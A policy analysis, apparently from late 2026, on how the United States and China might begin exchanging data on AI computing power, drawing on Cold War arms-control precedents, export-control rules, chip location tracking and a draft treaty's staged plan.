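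That October, CNN reported that Washington had discussed reciprocal visits to test sites and that China had proposed visits to weapons laboratories. Senior Chinese officials denied making that proposal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). If such visits took place, they would be the best recent evidence that talks can open secret sites in China.

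Xi's statement in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 contained another small sign of movement. It omitted China's traditional condition for negotiating, that the United States and Russia first cut their arsenals deeply. The three-way dialogue on nuclear risks that Xi, Trump and Putin announced that day could show whether the omission meant anything.

### What the successes had in common

Anyone who traces the INF Treaty back will find a hotline, because the treaty succeeded and historians looked for its origins. The record is less favorable to dialogue if one starts with the talks and follows what became of them.

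| Talks | A limit or ban that needed data? | What they produced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts' talks on policing a test ban, 1958–59 | Yes, proposed | Technical advice; a partial ban in 1963 without inspections |
| US–Soviet hotline, 1963 | No | An emergency line |
| SALT, 1969–79 | Yes | Agreed national totals in 1979 |
| INF talks, to 1987 | Yes | Site lists and inspections |
| NRDC and Soviet Academy, from 1986 | Yes, proposed | Seismic data from near a secret test site |
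| US–China laboratory exchanges, 1990s | Partly, the 1996 test ban | Joint demonstrations; China refused a seismic project |
| Five nuclear powers' meetings, since 2010 | No | A glossary of nuclear terms, but no Chinese warhead count |
| US–China memoranda, 2014 | No | Voluntary, confidential notices |
| US–China nuclear talks, 2023 | No | Nothing before China suspended them |

Only SALT and the INF talks led governments to exchange agreed figures about their weapons. Both were negotiations over a limit, and each side used the figures to establish which weapons the other had to limit or destroy. NRDC's project fits the pattern, since its data were meant to show that a ban could work. Talks that weren't aimed at a limit produced no comparable data. The table isn't a random sample, because it omits talks that nobody wrote about, but adding forgotten failures would only lower the success rate.

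The five powers' glossary counts particularly against the first premise. China coordinated the work, but eleven years after the glossary was published in 2015, Beijing still hadn't said how many warheads it had. Agreeing on what a chip or a cluster is would make a later exchange of data easier, but this example gives little reason to expect that it would lead to one.

Both sides also had something to gain in the successful cases. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union gave up 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, but in return the Soviet Union got American missiles removed from Europe. In the nuclear talks of 2023, China had a much smaller arsenal than the United States and was expanding it, so it could easily see openness as a concession without a matching benefit.

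Another condition was that the other side already knew much of what would be disclosed. American satellites had counted Soviet silos for years before Moscow confirmed a total in 1979, so the confirmation gave away less than it would have in 1963. Large data centres partly meet this condition because satellites can see them too. But visibility isn't enough to make a government disclose what it has. China, for example, hasn't done so for its missile silos, which are also visible.

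The successful agreements also needed leaders who wanted them and officials who kept working when relations were bad. Washington and Moscow kept negotiating through much of the 1970s and 1980s while they armed opposite sides in several wars. In the US–China cases, a spying scandal or an arms sale stopped the work.

The published record of US–China talks on AI includes nothing comparable to a launcher limit or a missile ban. Without an agreement that requires chip counts, officials have no obvious reason to ask for them. The precedents suggest that proposing a limit on AI would do more to bring compute data into the talks than several more years of exchanging views.

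Even the successes were temporary. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019, and the last US–Russian treaty with inspections expired in 2026. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) expresses doubt that the Cold War model can be adapted to three nuclear powers of similar standing. It describes new agreements about AI and nuclear weapons as more promising, and suggests that interest in managing AI could help nuclear diplomacy. Under this plan, AI talks would help revive arms control, which is nearly the reverse of using arms control as a model for AI.

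### Missiles and chips

A further objection is that even if missile talks had always led to data exchange, this would prove little about chips. Governments own missiles, build them for one purpose and keep them for decades, while companies own most AI chips, rent them to thousands of customers and replace them within a few years. A rival can roughly judge the threat from the number of missiles, but the number of chips doesn't show what they are used for.

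These differences matter most for lists and inspections. Soviet leaders could order a missile base opened to inspectors, but Washington would have to get site data from companies, and that data would be valuable to their competitors. Banned missiles had no innocent use, so an INF inspector who found one had proof of a violation. Finding 10,000 unlisted chips would prove that the list was wrong, but not that anyone had used them for something dangerous.

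Commercial ownership also has an advantage, according to Perry World House, because AI standards and testing practices are already partly public and so easier to cite in an agreement than those of a secret weapons programme. Companies also publish some of their chip numbers, as SpaceX did for Colossus 2, and they have to inform shareholders, which the Soviet missile industry did not.

Nuclear material is a closer comparison than missiles. Uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb, and companies trade it around the world. States declare their civil stocks to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors to check them. As a nuclear-weapon state, China chooses which of its civil sites to offer for inspection, so its arrangement is looser than most countries'. But China does let outsiders check a commercial technology with military uses.

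Pan's history suggests why China agreed. In the early 1980s, Beijing wanted American reactor technology, and Washington demanded commitments against the spread of nuclear weapons before it would trade. China joined the IAEA in 1984 and accepted some inspections, with American encouragement and training. After news broke in 1996 that a Chinese company had sold nuclear parts to Pakistan, Washington made stricter export controls another condition of trade, and American experts helped write them. Westinghouse later sold reactors to China.

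That exchange took more than 20 years and depended on Washington having something to sell that Beijing wanted. It began to break down in 2018, when the Trump administration heavily restricted civil nuclear exports to China because of concerns about theft and military use. Washington restricted AI chips before any bargain existed, so it would have to offer some of what it now withholds to get a similar exchange.

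## Obstacles to a first exchange of compute data, and proposals for one

A government that wants compute data from its rival has to give the rival a reason to share it. In late 2026, China would probably have lost more than it gained by publishing an accurate figure for its compute, because the United States could have used it to enforce its export controls. The United States had less to hide, but its government collected little data about the chips in the country.

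### What a Chinese figure would reveal

Outsiders disagree about how much compute China has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated in April 2026 that it had 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.8 to 4.8 million. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, put the figure at 4.6 million, according to ServerNews's *China Gets Around US Sanctions Through the Cloud*. IFP counts chips made in China, legal imports, smuggled chips, and chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

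| IFP estimate | Total, in H100-equivalents | Rented abroad | Smuggled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 4.6 million | About 1 million, or nearly a quarter | A further fifth |
| End of 2027, forecast before the latest US rule | 8.8 million | 2.8 million, or nearly a third | 7% |

The shares for 2026 come from Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, and those for 2027 from The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The smuggling figures don't fit together well. A fifth of 4.6 million is about 920,000, while 7% of 8.8 million is about 620,000, and smuggled chips don't normally disappear within a year, so the two shares may measure different things. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

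Even a single national total could expose the smuggling. Suppose Beijing announced that there were 3.6 million H100-equivalents in China, IFP's total without the rented chips. If American analysts could trace 2.7 million of them to legal sales and Chinese factories, they would conclude that most of the other 900,000 had been smuggled in.

A list of sites would reveal more. Authorities in Xinjiang and Qinghai approved 39 data centres whose operators planned to install over 115,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, which American rules restricted at the time. The plans appeared in investment documents and tenders that Bloomberg reviewed, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. These plans don't prove that the chips arrived, but an official list would come much closer to proof, and American prosecutors could use it to look for the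 sellers.

A breakdown by chip would also show how well China's own chip industry is doing. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor. US officials could use an official figure to judge whether that shortage is as severe as it looks from outside, and decide whether to tighten the limits on memory or on something else.

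Disclosing a compute figure would probably not help Beijing get the controls lifted, because American officials could take a low figure as evidence that the controls work and a high one as evidence that chips are getting past them.

### What an American figure would reveal

The United States has a large lead in AI computing power, and Beijing already knows it. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says the United States has roughly 16 times as much as China. A page from the Institute for Progress puts the advantage at 21 to 49 times, but only for chips produced in 2026 and assuming none reach China through exports or smuggling. Much of that range comes from whether Nvidia's newest chips are counted using 4-bit or 8-bit arithmetic.

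An official American total would settle such questions for Chinese planners, who might respond by spending more. It might also be politically awkward in the United States. Opponents of slowing AI development argue that a slowdown would let China catch up, and David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, has said that "every month counts". A 16-fold lead in computing power makes that risk sound less urgent. But it overstates the lead in models, because the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind.

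Site locations are more sensitive, since an enemy could use them to bomb or sabotage a data centre. But Epoch AI's public database already lists the largest commercial sites. The main secrets are probably the military and intelligence clusters and the names of customers using commercial ones. Washington could leave these out, but its list would then omit the sites Beijing cared about most.

### What each side could gain

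The main benefit of disclosure would be fewer worst-case estimates. If China had 1.8 million H100-equivalents and American planners prepared for 4.8 million, they would be overestimating its computing power by a factor of 2.7. They might then justify skipping a safety test by saying that China was about to catch up. Chinese planners could similarly overestimate the computing power of secret American clusters.

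A declaration would correct such a mistake only if the other side believed it. ChinaTalk's researchers would find any number between 1.8 and 4.8 million plausible, so China would need to support a total in that range with further evidence, such as a few sites that outsiders could check.

Washington would gain more than Beijing from an exchange of compute totals. ChinaTalk's researchers want a credible figure for China's compute partly to find out how well the export controls are working. Beijing would mostly receive information it could assemble from American company filings.

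The two governments would also need a baseline if they ever wanted to limit AI development. A rule that neither may expand its computing power by more than half in a year, for example, would be unworkable without an agreed starting figure. Exchanging the figures before anyone proposes such a rule has some advantage, because once a limit depends on the starting figure, each side can gain more room to grow by overstating its computing power.

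### The rule of 16 November

Since 2022, American rules have barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, so many rented them in Southeast Asia. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to stop this, and it took effect three days later. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP).

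TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 can do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 and the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. If a data centre in Malaysia rented 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, their combined TPP would be 15.8 million and the rental would require a licence. A rental of 700 would total 11.1 million and would not require one, unless a linked data centre supplied enough chips to make up the difference.

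Operators who already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The deadline is 17 February 2027. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for buyers based in the United States.

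ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's compute but a third of the compute it can use to train the most advanced models, because foreign data centres have larger clusters. Three data centres in Johor, Malaysia, have about 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. For every ten percentage points of the rented supply that the rule stops, ChinaTalk expects China's advanced computing power to fall a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028.

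That depends on enforcement. The rule exempts systems that recommend videos or products, and ChinaTalk thinks operators could abuse this exemption. The rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could apparently still rent chips in Virginia.

The rule's record-keeping and reporting requirements may be its most important part for compute transparency. Suppliers must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether any of them has a Chinese owner. If the data centre refuses to answer, the supplier must treat the refusal as a warning sign. Exporters using the exception for American buyers must report their shipments every month. The US government will therefore learn about part of China's computing power, site by site, without the Chinese government's consent.

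The rule also makes it riskier for Beijing itself to disclose rented chips. BIS once advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It now holds that supplying chips for such rentals has been illegal since October 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). If China declared a million rented H100-equivalents and their locations, it could give BIS a list of suppliers to investigate.

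It is also unclear which country should declare these chips, which are in Malaysia, have Chinese users and were designed by Nvidia in California. China's total would exclude them if chips were counted by territory, but include them if they were counted by the user's headquarters, as in the November rule. The choice changes China's 2026 total by about a million.

### China's reply

China's commerce ministry responded on 17 November that the restrictions departed from the consensus between Trump and Xi. It threatened countermeasures should Washington "insist on going its own way" (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*). The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", its usual term for applying American law abroad (Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*).

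Beijing had some reason to feel misled. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit understanding under which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China allowed exports of critical minerals to the United States. American officials, in turn, complained that rare earth magnets were arriving too slowly.

China had not retaliated by the end of November, and on the 24th it extended the suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the trade truce but "retains a re-escalation switch".

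The negotiators have also kept the two subjects apart. In New York on 20 September they did not discuss the controls on chips or chipmaking equipment, according to a Reuters report cited in Infostart's *China and the US Also Discussed AI Safety Before the Trump–Xi Summit* (2026). Leaving the controls out probably made it easier to agree on the incident channel, but they would be much harder to leave out of a conversation about how many chips each country has.

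### The dispute over tracking and back doors

In 2025 the two countries argued about a small piece of compute data, the location of a chip. American lawmakers wanted Nvidia's chips to report their location, to make smuggled chips harder to resell. That July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer questions about possible back doors in the H20, a slower chip made for the Chinese market. A back door is a hidden way for an outsider to get into a system or switch it off. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

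By December 2025, Nvidia had built software to estimate a chip's location. It measures how long the chip takes to exchange messages with Nvidia's servers, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 km of the server. A slow reply doesn't prove the chip is far away, because a busy network could have delayed it.

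The software was optional at first. Diario Libre's *Nvidia Tightens Control Over the Location of Its Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use it, which would help BIS with audits. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The software already covered more than 100,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number in SpaceX's filing for Colossus 2.

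Nvidia's location tool runs on the customer's server and sends basic information about the hardware to an Nvidia cloud service. United Daily News' *Nvidia Tightens AI Chip Export Controls* stresses that it is neither a satellite tracker inside the chip nor a remote off switch. Security specialists quoted in TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* think location checks can work without weakening a chip's security.

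Chinese officials may not find this reassuring. They would have to trust software from an American company, which must obey American law. The dispute suggests that China would reject any monitoring system built by one side, even if it recorded only locations. Equipment developed in the open, as Bucknall and colleagues suggest, would have a better chance of being accepted.

### What each government already collects

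The US government came close to having a register of large clusters. Biden's 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to collect reports on them, and BIS proposed the reporting rules in September 2024. Companies would have reported every quarter on any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second and on any training run above the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, including those planned for the next six months. In 8-bit arithmetic, the cluster threshold equals about 50,000 H100s. Colossus 2, at 2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second, has 22 times that capacity.

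Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finalised the proposal. Another Biden rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, included reporting requirements for companies with special permission to build data centres abroad, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule formally ended it.

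No federal requirement to report clusters inside the United States appears to have replaced them. American officials can read public company filings and air-quality permits, and the intelligence agencies may know more. But BIS may soon have better records of chips in Johor than in Virginia. The US government may therefore have no official total to send the Chinese government.

China publishes more statistics than the United States, but they are hard to use. In August 2025 its industry ministry said the country's AI computing capacity had reached 788 exaFLOPS at the end of June. This dated, official, national figure comes closer to level 2 of the transparency scale than anything the US government has published. It falls short of that level because press reports of the announcement generally didn't explain how the ministry measured capacity. The figure equals about 800,000 H100s if the ministry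 used 16-bit arithmetic, or about 400,000 if it used 8-bit.

Local figures have the same gap. Tom's Hardware cites an official claim that a data centre in Xinjiang has 24,000 petaFLOPS, supposedly equivalent to 12,000 H100s. That equivalence holds only if the figure is for 8-bit arithmetic. If it is for 16-bit, the site would match about 24,000 H100s.

Private estimates are higher than the ministry's. The research firm IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur expect China to reach 2,576.5 exaFLOPS of "intelligent computing power" in 2026, according to Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. Their growth rate implies about 1,370 exaFLOPS for 2025. Strider (2025), an American company that sells intelligence on China, also claimed that China's capacity far exceeded its official targets, but gave no total in its press release.

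Beijing is in some ways better placed than Washington to produce a proper count of computing capacity. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes a national network that is meant to pool the computing resources of public and private data centres, and its operators need to know what is connected to it. But owners of smuggled chips might prefer not to connect them, or to describe them vaguely, and local officials with targets to meet have an incentive to report more capacity than they have.

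A third country may end up with the best data on the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

### Official positions on global rules

Trump rejected "globalist regulation" at the APEC summit and said that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, VOA reports. He called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people had to watch. Yet that same week he said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited by Mint.

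The two statements are compatible if Trump objects to international bodies but not to deals between leaders. He might then agree to exchange figures directly with Beijing but refuse to send the same figures to the United Nations. His administration hasn't proposed either. Bessent said in September that he wanted the two sides to agree on the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and hackers who don't work for a state (*US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*).

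China prefers larger forums. On 16 July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. An editorial in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, says it began with 29 members and soon had 37, mostly developing countries. They include Malaysia and Indonesia, where Chinese companies rent many of their chips. The editorial says WAICO's purpose is to keep Western companies from monopolising AI, and doesn't mention members reporting their computing power.

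Washington has its own group, Pax Silica, whose 26 signatories want AI supply chains that depend less on China. A group that includes only one of the two countries can't arrange an exchange between them, so the bilateral dialogue is a more likely place for a first step, even though it fits Beijing's stated preference less well.

### The staged plan in a draft treaty

The most detailed published plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes an appendix on how the United States and China could get from ordinary diplomacy to a treaty. The appendix presents this as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

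| Stage | What the two countries would do | Level on the scale | What existed by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | Issue a joint declaration on responsible AI; track chips and make "limited declarations" about them | Probably 2 | Principles on human control; no declarations |
| Two | Open secure channels; confidentially disclose each year the hardware, locations and capacities behind the most important AI systems; give notice of major training runs | 3 and 4 | Agreement on an incident channel; no disclosures |
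| Three | Negotiate limits on training and test ways to verify how chips are used | 5 | Nothing |
| Four | Put the treaty into force | 5 | Nothing |

Washington and Beijing have thus agreed on parts of the first two stages, but only on the parts that reveal nothing about their chips.

The treaty at the end of the plan would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a limit Colossus 2 would pass in about 19 minutes at 40% of its peak speed. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. By the draft's own account, the treaty would give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets and impose costs on industry.

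The strongest objection to the plan is that the site lists disclosed in stage two would help a government target an attack more accurately. Article XII of the draft would allow a country to sabotage or bomb another's AI hardware, as a last resort, if it had credible evidence of a forbidden project. Supporters could reply that only the final treaty would allow strikes, that satellites already show the largest sites, and that a country worried about an attack has more to fear from a rival who is guessing. This reply is fair for commercial data centres but less convincing for hidden military ones, which the plan would eventually have to cover.

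The order of the stages is another weakness. The two countries would exchange data in stage two and begin negotiating limits only in stage three, the reverse of the Cold War order. This has the advantage that neither side would be bargaining over a limit when it reported its figures, but it also gives them little reason to report any.

### Smaller first steps

By early December, no one had publicly proposed exchanging compute data through the 2026 dialogue. The IDAIS scientists had come closest by calling for registers of large training runs. Four modest options would follow from the interests described above.

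The easiest first step would be a joint text on how to count compute (level 1), using a unit that accounts for the bit length of the numbers, as TPP does. Beijing could object that adopting TPP would make the export controls look legitimate. Experts could avoid this by giving a similar formula a new name. But agreeing on a unit would show little about whether either side was willing to disclose anything.

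The two governments could instead make a level 2 exchange, publishing their national totals on the same day, counting only chips on their own territory and leaving out the types. But Washington could still estimate the number of smuggled chips by subtraction. Beijing could protect itself by giving a range, such as 3 to 5 million H100-equivalents, but American analysts already have roughly that range. Washington would need a more precise figure to learn anything useful, and that would embarrass Beijing.

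Giving notice of very large training runs (level 4) would avoid this problem because it doesn't require counting all the chips. Each government could tell the other, perhaps through the incident channel, that one of its companies would start a run above an agreed size within three months. American companies would object that this gives competitors a hint about their next model. But the notice could leave out the company and the location, and competitors can often guess as much from the construction of a new data centre anyway. A bigger practical problem is that Washington has no rule requiring companies to report such runs to it.

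The last option is to trade chips for data. Washington could license chip sales to China on condition that the buyer report where the chips are and let someone verify it. That would provide a partial list of sites (level 3) and some inspection (level 5). Part of this arrangement already exists. Since January 2026, according to ServerNews, American officials have considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China if, among other conditions, the Chinese customer adopts procedures for complying with export rules.

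Beijing has shown little interest so far. It has in effect blocked imports of the H200 to make Chinese companies buy domestic chips, Hindustan Times reports, and Bessent has spoken of a "paucity" of orders. But Chinese companies clearly still want American chips. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in data centres in Southeast Asia, though BIS returned their applications without action. Opponents in Washington would also argue that the extra chips would strengthen China more than the data would help the United States.

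Washington's bargaining position will probably weaken as China makes more of its own chips. The bank UBS estimates that Chinese chipmakers could supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. If that is right, Washington has perhaps two years in which an offer of chips in exchange for data would be likely to tempt Beijing.
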